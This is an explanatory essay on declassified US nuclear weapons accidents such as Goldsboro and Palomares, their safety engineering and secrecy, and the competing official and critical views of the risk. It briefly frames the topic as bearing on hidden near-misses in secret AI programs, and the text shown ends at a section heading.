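# US nuclear weapons accidents revealed decades later, and what they suggest about near-misses in secret AI programs

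## How the weapons were armed, what counted as an accident, and what was kept secret

The US military had at least 32 accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, according to the Department of Defense's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons 1950-1980*. Bombers crashed with bombs aboard or burned on the runway, crews dropped weapons into the sea to save failing aircraft, and in 1980 a missile blew up in its silo. None of the accidents caused a nuclear explosion. The public often heard about an accident within a day but didn't learn how serious it had been until decades later.

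The standard example is the crash near Goldsboro, North Carolina, on January 24, 1961, when a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over farmland. According to UNC Libraries' *This Month in North Carolina History*, local newspapers reported the crash and the bombs the next day, along with the Air Force's assurance that the bombs were unarmed and the area was in no danger from radiation. But in a secret 1969 memo, Parker Jones wrote that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. Jones was an engineer at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the electrical and safety parts of US nuclear weapons. The public did not see his memo until 2013. The journalist Eric Schlosser obtained it through a Freedom of Information Act request, according to Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident*.

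Some people take the accident record as evidence that the safeguards worked, because thirty years of crashes and fires never caused a nuclear explosion. Others think luck was partly responsible and secrecy hid how much. The dispute also bears on secret programs today, including any that develop AI, because their near-misses might stay secret too. A near-miss is an event that did little or no harm but could have caused a catastrophe if one or a few things had gone differently. To weigh either view, readers need to know something about what had to happen before a bomb of that era could explode, and what officials could say about an accident afterwards.

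### How a bomb fired

A nuclear bomb of the 1950s or 1960s had a core of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, called the pit, inside a shell of conventional high explosive. When detonators around the shell all fire at once, the explosion squeezes the core evenly from every side until a chain reaction runs through it in about a millionth of a second. In a hydrogen bomb, this first stage ignites a second, much more powerful one.

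Firing every detonator at the same moment takes a strong burst of electricity, which the bomb has to store beforehand in a capacitor. Much of the safety engineering of the 1950s came down to keeping electricity away from that last circuit until several other things had happened. Weaver's account, together with the Sandia accident reports in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), gives roughly this series for a parachute bomb like the Mark 39, the type at Goldsboro:

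1. A crew member set a control in the aircraft to "arm". This sent a 28-volt signal to a small motor in the bomb, and the motor turned the arm/safe switch (also called the ready-safe switch).
2. The bomb left the aircraft. Cords attached to the plane pulled out safing pins, and a generator inside the bomb began to supply power.
3. The parachute opened and a timer ran. In many weapons, sensors also had to register the acceleration or air pressure of a real drop.
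4. Batteries came on and, if the arm/safe switch stood at "arm", power reached the firing circuit.
5. The fuze set off the detonators, either at a chosen height or on the ground.

A crash could complete most of the arming sequence by itself. A bomb that falls out of a disintegrating bomber loses its pins and may open its parachute, just as if the crew had released it. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) lists this first among the lessons of the accidents of the 1950s and 1960s. Only the first step required a human decision, and even then the signal sent to the bomb was ordinary direct current at the same voltage as the aircraft's power supply. Weaver lists ways the switch could turn unintentionally: a loose wire, a short circuit, or a crew member who bumped the control or played with it out of boredom.

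The number of safeguards on a bomb is a poor measure of how safe it was in an accident. In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff counted "four separate control mechanisms" that had to operate before a weapon detonated, but an accident could itself trigger some of them. A bomb falling free of its aircraft could have only one left to prevent detonation.

Crews usually armed the bomb with a control box called the T-249, which they also used to choose between an air burst and a ground burst. In a 1959 study, Sandia considered locking the box or adding a switch behind glass, like a fire alarm. Safety experts still thought it "too easy to arm a bomb", according to a Sandia history cited by the National Security Archive (2022). They wanted a second switch elsewhere in the cockpit so that a second crew member would have to confirm the intent to release.

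### Two kinds of explosion

In official reports of these accidents, "detonation" refers to the high explosive, which a hard impact or a long fire can set off with much the same effect as a large conventional bomb. In August 1950 a B-29 crashed and burned at an air base in California. The explosive in its nuclear bomb went off after firefighters had fought the blaze for 12 to 15 minutes, and the crash and explosion together killed 19 people. In March 1958 a B-47 accidentally dropped a bomb on Mars Bluff, South Carolina. The explosion nearly destroyed a family's house and left a crater 60 to 70 feet across, according to the notes in *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981), an annotated reprint of the official list by the Center for Defense Information, a private research group. Neither aircraft was carrying its bomb's nuclear core.

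With the core inside, the same blast breaks it into fine particles and scatters them, which can contaminate a wide area but is not a nuclear explosion. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) defines a nuclear detonation as a release of energy through a nuclear process, in about a microsecond, equal to 4 or more pounds of TNT. Even a small nuclear weapon yields far more than that, so the official statement that no accident has ever reached that threshold is a strong claim.

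Whether an accident produces a significant nuclear yield depends partly on the weapon's design. If the high explosive goes off at one point, such as where a fragment strikes or a fire is hottest, it pushes on the core unevenly. Engineers call a weapon one-point safe if it is designed to release almost no nuclear energy when this happens. Under the current rule, the chance of such an explosion producing a nuclear yield above the equivalent of 4 pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million. The idea of one-point safety was gaining acceptance by 1959, and in 1968 Carl Walske, the defense secretary's assistant for atomic energy, made it a requirement for every weapon in the stockpile.

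One-point safety does not protect against the other kind of explosion, in which the arming steps are completed and all the detonators fire as designed. Preventing that depends on the electrical system, as it did at Goldsboro. The rule also doesn't settle what happens when weapons are close together. In 1960 and again in 1975, scientists at Los Alamos, a weapon design laboratory, considered whether one accidental explosion might set off neighboring weapons in a bomber or in storage, a problem called POPCORN. In 1975 they wrote that "there may be a problem".

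### From separate cores to sealed pits

In the early years, the main safeguard was to keep the weapon's parts separate. The core traveled in its own capsule, and the crew put it into the bomb, by hand or with a mechanism, only when it was time to use the weapon. Plummer and Greenwood call this the ultimate in nuclear detonation safety, because there was no nuclear weapon until someone assembled the parts. In April 1950, a B-29 flew into a mountain near Albuquerque, and some of its bomb's high explosive burned. The capsule was on the aircraft, but the crew had not inserted it, so a nuclear explosion was impossible.

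The arrangement was slow, though, and in the 1950s the military came to fear that a Soviet first strike would leave no time for assembly. From the late 1950s the laboratories supplied sealed-pit weapons, which had the core built in permanently. According to *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011), the new design shielded the core from the environment, needed much less maintenance and suited forces on alert.

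The drawback was that every crash now involved a complete nuclear weapon, with switches and circuits replacing the old physical separation. Engineers had less evidence than they thought about how those parts would behave. They assumed, for instance, that soldered joints would melt in a fire and break the circuit, and that a short circuit to ground would disable the weapon. Donnell, Plummer and Greenwood, all of Sandia, agree that such assumptions had no technical basis and that some short circuits could make matters worse.

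The other new danger was contamination, which Lewis Strauss recognized early. He chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency then in charge of making the weapons. In 1958 he pointed out that a crash with a sealed-pit weapon could scatter plutonium beyond the reach of the blast and force an evacuation and a clean-up. President Eisenhower and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Nathan Twining, had given the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, an optimistic account of weapon safety. According to the National Security Archive, neither American knew that the new design was entering the arsenal.

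The accident at Palomares, a village on the Spanish coast, supported his point. In January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refueling tanker overhead, and the high explosive in two of its four bombs went off when they hit the ground. The United States shipped home about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation contaminated with plutonium. The high explosive in the Mars Bluff bomb had also gone off eight years earlier, but it left no plutonium behind.

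### Bombers on alert

How often a sealed-pit weapon might be in a crash depended on how the military used its bombers. In 1958 the Joint Chiefs required part of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's long-range nuclear bombers, to stay on continual alert, "fully armed". One of two ways to do this was ground alert, in which loaded bombers stood at their bases with crews who could take off within 15 minutes. By July 1961 the command had raised the share of its bombers on ground alert from about a third to half, the Center for Defense Information reports.

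Airborne alert kept B-52s carrying hydrogen bombs in the air around the clock, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all. In the early 1960s, as many as 50 to 70 were up at once, each with one to four bombs. The flights, code-named Chrome Dome, were so long that the bombers had to refuel repeatedly in mid-air. The Palomares bomber was attempting its third refueling. The Goldsboro aircraft was also on airborne alert, as was the B-52 that crashed near Thule, Greenland, in January 1968, the year the practice ended.

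Bombers on ground alert had accidents too. In December 1964, during an exercise at Bunker Hill Air Force Base in Indiana, a B-58 turned onto an icy runway behind another aircraft, was hit by that aircraft's jet blast and slid off the pavement. It struck a concrete box and burned, along with parts of the five nuclear weapons aboard. Carl Carlson, the physicist who apparently drafted Sandia's 1959 study, had accepted that forces in this state of readiness could never be perfectly safe and that safety was "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages."

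### What counted as an accident

The armed services used code words to report trouble with nuclear weapons, graded by seriousness. The Navy defined them in 1978 as follows.

| Code word | What it covered |
|---|---|
| Nucflash | An accidental or unauthorized event, with a possible nuclear detonation, that could create a risk of war with the Soviet Union |
| Broken Arrow | An actual or possible detonation without the risk of war; the burning or non-nuclear detonation of a weapon; radioactive contamination; seizure, theft or loss; a hazard to the public |
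| Bent Spear | Any other significant incident |
| Dull Sword | Any lesser incident |

In a well-known Bent Spear incident in August 2007, the Air Force mistakenly flew six nuclear warheads on a B-52. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported the new handling rules that followed.

For its 1981 list the Defense Department used a definition close to that of a Broken Arrow. An accident is an unexpected event involving nuclear weapons or their components that results in at least one of these:

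- a launch, firing or use that could create the risk of war
- a nuclear detonation
- the burning or non-nuclear detonation of a weapon or a radioactive component
- radioactive contamination
- seizure, theft or loss, including the deliberate jettisoning of a weapon
- a public hazard, "actual or implied"

The definition depends on what happened to the hardware, not on how close a weapon came to a nuclear explosion. The list gives one entry to Goldsboro and one to a B-47 that vanished over the Mediterranean in 1956 with two capsules of nuclear material but no bomb, so no nuclear explosion was possible. Events could be worrying without meeting the definition. In 1966 a nuclear warhead came off its missile aboard the frigate USS *Luce*, fell about eight feet and was dented, and the researchers who compiled the list classed this as a significant incident. Jones's memo mentions several weapons that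 had flown with the arm/safe switch already turned because of shorted wires or human error. If the aircraft landed safely, such a flight does not seem to meet any part of the definition, but it may matter more to anyone interested in near-misses than the loss at sea of a bomb without a core.

### What stayed secret, and how to ask for it

Ordinary national security secrets in the United States carry a date or event that ends their classification, unless an agency exempts them, but nuclear weapon secrets do not. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a separate category, Restricted Data, for information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons and the production of their nuclear material. In 1954 Congress split off Formerly Restricted Data, which deals mainly with the military use of the weapons, so that service personnel could see it without a lengthy clearance. Despite its name,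 this information is still secret. The U.S. Department of Energy's *RD/FRD Indicators* (2026), a booklet for officials who review old files, explains that neither category lapses with age. Only Energy Department reviewers may declassify Restricted Data, but reviewers from either the Energy or the Defense Department may declassify Formerly Restricted Data.

A thorough report on a weapon accident is likely to include information from both categories, since it has to say where the weapon was and how its internal parts behaved. The booklet lists both the location of US nuclear weapons, "past or present", and one-point safety as potentially sensitive. Its key words include "Broken Arrow", "Bent Spear", "Dull Sword" and "Chrome Dome", and reviewers who find any of these in a nuclear context should refer the document to the Energy Department for review. The department promises to clear harmless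 documents. But reviewers face no penalty for referring too much, and the law requires them to go through most historical files page by page, so the system tends to delay release.

The Defense Department will normally neither confirm nor deny that a nuclear weapon is at any particular place, because weapon locations are secret. After an accident, it may or may not admit that weapons were present, depending on "the possibility of public hazard or alarm." The Air Force acknowledged the Goldsboro bombs at once. At Palomares, where the Spanish government did not want the nuclear aspect mentioned, Air Force press officers told reporters that "the thing that is not a bomb" was still missing. The 1981 list names only two overseas sites, Palomares and Thule, and gives diplomatic considerations as the reason.

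Outsiders can request the records in two main ways. Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone may ask a federal agency for records. The agency can withhold whatever it considers still secret, and the requester can then appeal or sue. Mandatory declassification review is narrower, since the requester identifies a particular classified document and the agency must examine whether it still needs protection. Sandia's February 1961 analysis of the Goldsboro bombs came out through FOIA, and its 1959 safety study came out through a declassification review.

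Either route can take years. In March 2014 the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, filed a FOIA request for a history of weapon safety by William Stevens, a retired Sandia official. It published the history, with parts blacked out, in November 2022. Stevens had prepared a pared-down version to circulate widely inside the government, but the Energy Department then raised its classification to Secret. Some requests produce no records. The Black Vault, a website that collects declassified files, asked in 2009 for a Navy summary of its nuclear weapon accidents and learned in March 2015 that the Navy had shredded it.

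## The official view: the safeguards worked and secrecy was needed

"There never has been even a partial inadvertent U.S. nuclear detonation," the U.S. Department of Defense wrote in its 1981 list of accidents, despite the severe stresses that crashes and fires had put on the weapons. No declassified document has overturned that fact, which supports the people who built and ran the arsenal. The list adds that the safety devices worked as designed in three of the accidents. These were a transport plane that burned with its bomb in Louisiana in 1959, an air-defense missile that exploded and burned in New Jersey in 1960, and a B-52 that ran out of fuel over California in March 1961 and crashed with two bombs aboard. The entry for the Goldsboro accident, seven weeks before the California crash, doesn't mention safety devices working and records only that no explosion occurred.

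The absence of accidental nuclear detonations is stronger evidence that the safeguards worked if there were many accidents that could have caused one. But officials also cited the weapons' design as evidence.

### Why one surviving barrier could be enough

*Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961), a secret report by Sandia Corporation, which then managed the laboratory, is the fullest statement of that argument. Sandia's engineers assumed that a bad crash would break parts of the weapon and that nobody could fully predict which ones. To keep the probability of a nuclear yield low under any likely combination of failures, they required at least two arming functions that drew on independent sources.

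The switches and sensors in the arming sequence provided part of the protection against accidental detonation, since each responded to a different condition. Engineers stored energy at 28 volts, too low to fire the detonators until another component converted it to high voltage. They could also require signals to arrive in a set order or use heat-sensitive links that cut a circuit in a fire.

A hypothetical example shows the appeal of the official view. Suppose a bomb has three barriers, and each fails in one accident in a thousand. If they fail independently, all three fail together in one accident in a billion. If a crash is certain to knock out two of them, the third still holds 999 times in 1,000. On this view, the switch that held at Goldsboro worked as designed, and the bomb had several barriers because some might fail. But in the example, losing two barriers makes an explosion a million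 times more likely than the designers intended, and the risk now depends entirely on how reliable the last barrier is.

The multiplication is also valid only if the barriers are independent. Sandia's engineers worried about "sneak" circuits, in which parts that are safe on their own interact to create an unsafe condition. They also said it was increasingly hard for any one group to understand a whole weapon system in detail.

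Part of the official case was that people other than the designers reviewed the weapons' safety. A Defense Department directive of June 1960 required safety studies of every nuclear weapon system during development, before deployment and within a year after deployment. As far as practicable, the reviewers were not to be people responsible for designing or producing the weapon, and they could file minority reports. The Air Force's safety group had already completed about 70 studies or reviews by then, according to Stevens (2001), *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*. The president also had to approve the safety rules for any weapon flown in peacetime. When Eisenhower approved flights with sealed-pit weapons in 1958, he asked for regular progress reports, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DOD Maneuver of Special Munitions* (1958). The public knew little about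 these safeguards.

### What the risk figures covered

The earliest official estimates of the risk contained no numbers. In March 1958, the Joint Chiefs wrote that safety controls had reduced the risk of an inadvertent detonation to a "negligible factor," according to the National Security Archive. That August, a briefing officer told Eisenhower that the probability of such a detonation was extremely remote for a sealed-pit weapon "with proper safety controls," and that "in fact, it approaches zero."

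The officer gave this assurance to help win the president's permission. The *Briefing for the President on SAC Operations with Sealed-Pit Weapons* (1958) begins with a request for authority to start ground and airborne alert operations with these weapons at an early date. The assurance applied only if the controls were proper. It also gave no probability per bomb or per flight, which the president would have needed to judge the risk of a program meant to run for years.

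In July 1957, Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, asked Lewis Strauss how the weapons could be made safer. His question led to Sandia's February 1959 study, in which Carl Carlson put the risk of a spontaneous nuclear detonation at one in a hundred million, excluding human error.

That reassuring figure covers only the hazard that worried the engineers least. In the 1961 report, which updated Carlson's study, "spontaneous" meant that the devices inside a weapon operated by themselves, with no crash or fire to set them off. Sandia Corporation treated accident conditions, human mistakes and deliberate unauthorized acts as separate hazards, and rated the spontaneous kind "extremely low" relative to them. The engineers wrote that the probability of an accident's shock, crushing and fire triggering a weapon was relatively small but could never be assumed to be negligible. They called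 human behavior "the least understood major factor bearing on nuclear safety."

Human error was not a remote possibility either. An appendix to the 1961 report blames it for two accidental bomb drops, one in New Mexico in 1957, when a crew member touched an exposed release cable, and the one in South Carolina. Carlson knew this was a gap. He wanted weapons that could resist "gross human misconduct, sabotage, and impulsive or psychotic actions", and he favored a sealed, tamper-proof "wooden" bomb that would give people fewer reasons to handle the critical parts. The figure of one in a hundred million is easy to misquote as the chance that an American bomb would go off by accident.

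The standard of the late 1960s came out of a dispute about units. A typical requirement at the time limited the probability of a premature nuclear detonation to one in a million, but didn't say whether that meant per weapon, per year or per accident. Carl Walske, at the Pentagon, saw the political danger. If it meant per weapon, and the stockpile held about 10,000 weapons, then the risk for the country was

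10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/100,

which no one in authority could accept. Sandia's designers told him they had meant one in a million per accident. In March 1968 Walske issued two limits for the period before launch, which Stevens reprints:

- one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime, in normal storage and operation
- one in a million per warhead for each accident or other abnormal exposure

The first limit, multiplied by 10,000 weapons, gives a risk of one in 100,000 over the life of the stockpile, which Stevens calls "probably an acceptable level of risk." The National Security Archive, summarizing a 1987 Sandia history by R. N. Brodie, instead describes the standard as an annual risk of no more than one in a million for an arsenal of at least ten thousand weapons. The two versions roughly agree if a warhead serves for about ten years. The annual risk under the accident limit depends on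 the number of accidents. The official list averages about one a year, some involving several weapons, so a stockpile that met the limit would face a risk of perhaps a few in a million each year.

Walske's limits applied to malfunctions of the warhead's own components when it received no input signals except specified ones, such as monitoring signals. They don't seem to cover an arming signal sent by a crew member's mistake or a short circuit in the aircraft. The limits were also targets for future designs, and the bombers on alert in 1968 carried older weapons. Stevens, who took over Sandia's nuclear safety department that year, soon lost faith in such estimates. He thought the risk estimates from defense contractors were too small to be supportable, and he and a colleague at Sandia's Livermore branch agreed to leave probabilities out of their own safety analyses.

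### Safety against readiness

No one on the official side claimed that the weapons were as safe as they could be. General Thomas Power, who commanded the Strategic Air Command, explained why in a letter to the Air Force chief of staff in February 1959, the same month as Carlson's study. He thought an accidental detonation was "extremely remote", partly because of the cockpit controls and a "Two-Man Policy" for crews. But he wanted "a point of balance" between safety and "weapon reliability and quick reaction time", and he thought some safety features were in the wrong place. He disliked the lanyards that pulled out a bomb's safing pins and proposed an arrangement that would suit operations better. Sandia's analysts also wanted the lanyards removed, but for safety, after the Goldsboro bomber pulled the pins as it broke up.

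Power presumably reasoned that a safety measure that slowed the bombers' response could leave the country in more danger by making a Soviet first strike more tempting. Carlson accepted a version of this when he wrote that the laboratories had to give ground "safety-wise" to have "useful" weapons. Two years later Sandia's engineers were less sure that safety and usefulness had to be traded against each other. They argued that careful design could often add safety with almost no effect on operations, and that a safer weapon might even make a higher state of readiness tolerable. They still described a process in which the military set its operational requirements first and the laboratories then developed "adequately safe" weapons to meet them. Under that arrangement, safety work could improve the bombs on alert but had little influence on how many there were.

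By 1981 officials could add that the weapons had improved. In its list, the Defense Department said that more modern designs had better, redundant safety features. This claim had some basis. Between 1968 and 1970 Sandia worked on an experimental "super-safe" bomb whose ready/safe switch turned only when it received a train of pulses. A plain 28-volt current, which a short circuit could supply, would no longer turn it.

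Some outsiders came to accept much of the claim. In 1990, a panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell produced a critical congressional review of weapons safety. *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, published in 1995 by the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organization, reports that retirements of older weapons and changes in handling had mostly resolved the panel's concerns. It also reports that Drell no longer thought redesigning the nuclear components for greater safety was worth the harm to reliability, arms control and nonproliferation.

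The later claim is hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. The sealed-pit bombs of 1958 were modern at the time, and if the risk already "approaches zero," there is very little left to improve.

### Reasons for keeping accidents secret

The security argument for secrecy is strongest when someone could exploit a flaw by knowing about it. The National Security Archive (2022) describes a safety review of the Navy's Polaris A-3 missile, which found that a knowledgeable crew member could launch the missile by tampering with the metal shields around its launch circuits. The Navy eventually had to make changes costing millions of dollars. Publishing the flaw before then would have shown a disaffected sailor what to tamper with.

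Stevens had a similar worry about the manuals issued to military crews. They described the inside of the weapons in such detail that they might help someone set one off without authority, and the 1961 report recommended cutting them back. It also proposed coded switches to prevent unauthorized use, but cautioned that an enemy might find a way to use such a system to disable much of the arsenal. An honest account of a near-miss can pose the same problem, because explaining which switch held and why the others failed requires describing the circuit.

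Secrecy about locations is harder to defend after an accident, because a burning bomber is easy to locate. Official confirmation also reveals that the aircraft was carrying nuclear weapons, and an adversary might learn something about alert routes and bases from that.

Nuclear accidents also affected allied governments. In March 1958, after a bomber carrying a nuclear weapon burned at an American base in Morocco, George Vest, a political adviser at the US European Command, wrote that accidents would become more likely as Western Europe "becomes saturated with nuclear stockpiles." He wanted American diplomats and local officials to be ready for them. Spain wanted to keep the nuclear aspect of Palomares out of the news, which showed how awkward the subject could be for a host country. In 1985 Colonel Michael Barrett Seaton, of the State Department, wrote that the damage to US national security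 from any future accident would depend largely on how well the two governments managed the emergency. He seems to have been referring in large part to damage to relations with the host country.

In the 1959 Sandia study, Carlson feared that an outcry from the public and foreign governments after an accidental nuclear explosion could bring a "disastrous curtailment" of the country's readiness and nuclear forces. This was an argument for preventing such an explosion, but it also supplies a motive for hiding a near-miss, since news of one might produce a milder form of the same reaction.

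Whether that would be a security reason or a political one depends on who has to learn the secret for the harm to follow. The Polaris flaw becomes dangerous only if a saboteur knows about it. Curtailment could happen without an enemy, if voters, legislators or an allied government learned something true about the risk and decided that they wanted fewer bombers on alert. Carlson could reply that the loss of readiness would weaken the country's defenses whoever caused it. He would be right about the consequences, but he would be treating the public's judgment as a threat on a question that the public had some right to decide. His fear did have some basis. The Defense Department gave the crashes at Palomares and Thule as one of three reasons for ending airborne alert in 1968, along with its rising cost and the arrival of long-range missiles that could do part of the bombers' work. The curtailment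 does not seem to have been disastrous in that case.

Officials acknowledged the general danger. In *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, a public handbook of 1962, the Atomic Energy Commission and the Defense Department wrote that "there is always a possibility" of an accidental explosion, as the Center for Defense Information later pointed out. But they withheld how particular accidents had unfolded, so readers could not tell whether the possibility was remote or serious. In his 2001 history, Stevens wrote that people "must be encouraged to realize" that the risks of an unintentional detonation "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known", but the public could not read the history until 2022.

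## The critics' view: luck played a part and secrecy hid it

Some of the most persistent critics of nuclear weapon safety had spent their careers building the weapons. Robert Peurifoy worked at Sandia for 39 years and directed its weapon development. William Stevens, the first head of Sandia's nuclear safety department, did not believe accidents were a grave threat when he started the job. According to *Case study reducing catastrophic risk from inside the US*, he changed his mind when he read the accident reports. R. N. Brodie wrote Sandia's 1987 history of weapon safety. Two outsiders then made much of this internal criticism public: Eric Schlosser, in his book *Command and Control* (2013), and William Burr, who publishes declassified documents at the National Security Archive.

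None of the critics thinks the safeguards were useless. Drollette (2023), in *Interview with Eric Schlosser*, asked how the country had avoided blowing itself up. Schlosser credited the designers' skill, military discipline, and "sheer luck". Luck here means the outcome depended on something nobody had designed to prevent an explosion, such as where a fragment struck or how soon the fire engines arrived.

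### Barriers that fail together

Engineers call it common-cause failure when one event disables several safety barriers at once. Designers who assume that three barriers fail independently might calculate that all three will fail in only one accident in a billion. But if one accident in 10,000 involves a fire that disables all three, the chance of losing every barrier is about one in 10,000, which is 100,000 times the designers' figure. A fourth barrier hardly helps if the same fire can destroy it too.

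Sandia's safety engineers burned and crushed weapon parts to see how they would fail. Weaver reports that circuit boards melted and shorted to places they should not have touched, wires from opposite sides of a warhead came into contact, and a blow or a stray signal could force a switch closed. A single fire could therefore remove a barrier and also supply the current that the barrier was there to block. In *Accidents and the bomb*, the historian Wellerstein (2014) describes a worst case in which melted solder connects the batteries to the firing switch. This would trigger the firing mechanism as if a crew had dropped the bomb on purpose. Wellerstein reports that the Sandia engineers thought this quite plausible for some weapons.

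Backups can also give people false confidence. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) give the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose booster joints had a second rubber seal behind the first. Managers approved a launch in cold weather partly because they trusted the second seal, but the failure of the first led the second to fail too.

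None of this proves that a burning bomb was likely to explode, since a fire can instead destroy a part that the weapon needs to detonate. The engineers complained that they couldn't tell which would happen. According to the National Security Archive's summary of Brodie's history, a formal review in the mid-1970s found that for every weapon in the stockpile, there were some accident conditions in which nobody could predict the threshold for a nuclear detonation. The analysts could not show "how 'unsafe' a weapon was."

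### Ready to fire, so never perfectly safe

Better engineering could reduce this uncertainty, but Brodie wrote that as long as assembled weapons existed, there was a "nonzero probability" that one would go off unintentionally. A usable weapon needs a path for energy to reach its detonators, and permanently blocking that path would make the weapon a dud. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never dilemma": the weapon must always work when the president orders it and never work otherwise. Extra switches help prevent unwanted detonations, but each is one more part that can fail in wartime. Schlosser says the only entirely safe weapons are those whose cores are kept elsewhere, an arrangement the military gave up in the 1950s.

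"Nonzero" is a weak claim by itself, because officials conceded it too and a limit of one in a million is also above zero. Schlosser goes further, saying that if the odds are above zero, an accidental detonation "will happen", perhaps tomorrow and perhaps in a million years. That follows only if the risk doesn't keep shrinking. At a steady one in a million a year, an explosion would become more likely than not after about 700,000 years, and nobody expects the same arsenal to be around by then. The size of the risk is what matters, and Stevens's view that the risks "cannot ever be really known" was more unsettling on this point than Brodie's.

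### What a clean record can show

An obvious answer to Stevens is to count. The official list has 32 accidents and no nuclear explosions, which sounds like a good record. But Schlosser, who has every reason to make the number large, says that 16 of the 32 could not have led to a nuclear detonation, because the bomb was incomplete or had no nuclear material in it. Treat the other 16 as equally dangerous. If each had a one-in-20 chance of ending in a nuclear explosion, which no president would have tolerated, the chance of getting through all 16 unharmed would still be

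(19/20)^16 ≈ 0.44.

If the risk is one in 100 per accident, the chance of a clean record rises to about 85 percent, and at the official target of one in a million, a clean record is practically certain. The actual record is consistent with all three figures. It is evidence against a risk as high as one in six, which would have produced a clean record only about 5 percent of the time, but it isn't enough to show whether the safety system was mediocre or superb.

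Sandia's safety department also concluded in the late 1960s, Weaver writes, that too few weapons had been in accidents to support any statistically significant result. He quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who compared taking reassurance from a clean record to taking it from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette. Even so, according to Brodie, senior officials reasoned after the mid-1970s review that since no accidental detonation had occurred, it was acceptable to do more studies and wait for better weapons.

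Counting only explosions also leaves out most of what investigators can learn from an accident. Even one accident can tell them a good deal about the risk if they know which barriers failed and what kept the accident from getting worse. That is why the critics care so much about near-misses and about who gets to read the reports.

### Sagan's test of two theories

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan examined the organizations that handled nuclear weapons, rather than the hardware. He used formerly classified records, many of them from the Strategic Air Command, to test two theories about hazardous technology.

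The more pessimistic theory is normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that have both interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, events follow a fixed sequence with little slack, so a fault spreads before anyone can stop it. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they come from the structure of the system, however careful its operators are, not because they are frequent. Nuclear forces on alert seemed to Sagan to have both properties, and to be tightly coupled by design, because they had to be able to retaliate at once.

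High-reliability theory began as a reply to Perrow. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are dangerous but have few disasters, and looked for what they had in common. They believed that a well-run organization can compensate for human frailties, not that people are perfectly rational. Sagan, quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019), called this "the much more plausible belief". Such an organization has leaders who put safety first and backups for its backups, trains constantly, and learns from its mistakes.

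The Strategic Air Command should have been a good case for the optimists, with its strict discipline, ample money and terrible consequences for failure. Sagan summarized what he found there, and in other commands, in his half of *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a debate with the political scientist Kenneth Waltz. Three of his cases come from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962:

- The command secretly put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, then launched the tenth on a test that it had scheduled earlier. Nobody seems to have considered what Soviet intelligence might make of a launch from that base.
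- At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, officers rigged their Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them on their own. When investigators came after the crisis, someone altered the evidence to keep this from higher authorities.
- Air defense headquarters received word that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. A radar operator had loaded a test tape of a simulated attack, and the staff realized the mistake only when no explosion came.

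These were risks of accidental war, and they are little evidence of whether a burning bomb would explode. A B-52 patrol over Thule, Greenland, combined the two dangers. The command kept a bomber circling above the early-warning radar there so that, if the radar went silent, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had attacked. But the bomber carried hydrogen bombs, and if it had crashed and one had exploded, the explosion would have looked like a Soviet attack. Sagan found no sign that anyone at headquarters or the Pentagon had thought of this. Even after the 1968 crash near Thule and the end of airborne alert, the command planned to send armed bombers back over the radar in future crises.

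### Why organizations did not learn

Sagan added a political argument to Perrow's theory. Organizations have goals besides safety, and the people in them may care more about output, budgets or promotion. After an accident, senior people have good reason to find fault with someone junior, because it clears them of responsibility and dismissing an operator costs less than redesigning a system. Operators know this, so they report as little as they can. In *On the Brink*, his review of Schlosser's book for The American Scholar, Sagan gives the example of an airman who died in the 1980 missile explosion at Damascus, Arkansas. The Air Force then blamed him for turning on a fan.

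Loyalty can have a similar effect. High-reliability theorists want a strong shared culture, but Sagan thought such a culture also made people protect the organization's reputation and scorn outsiders. In a small example from Stevens's history, Sandia's engineers developed sensing devices that would complete a weapon's arming only in real flight, and tactlessly introduced them to the military as "goofproofers". According to the National Security Archive, Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel.

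Secrecy makes both problems worse. Sagan argued that in countries that had built their weapons covertly, compartments within a program prevent thorough safety monitoring, and without public debate nobody challenges narrow military interests. The United States was more open, but its accident reports did not always reach the engineers who needed them. Sandia's 1959 safety study drew on data from armed services that were reluctant to share it, and recommended a channel for reporting every accident to the Atomic Energy Commission. Wellerstein writes that after a while the Air Force no longer told Sandia's engineers about every accident. Peurifoy and Stevens first saw a military list of about 1,000 accidents and incidents when Schlosser showed it to them.

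Wellerstein borrows the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's idea of a "certainty trough". People who build a technology know its weak points and have doubts, those who use it see only the finished figures and are the most confident, and outsiders trust it least. This may explain why generals and engineers with similar clearances disagreed so sharply. It would also mean that official reassurances could be sincere but wrong.

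Sagan concluded that the burden of proof lay with the optimists, who should have to show that nuclear weapons can be managed safely rather than appeal to "a perfect safety record that never really existed" (quoted in Borrie, 2014, *A Limit to Safety*).

### The best replies

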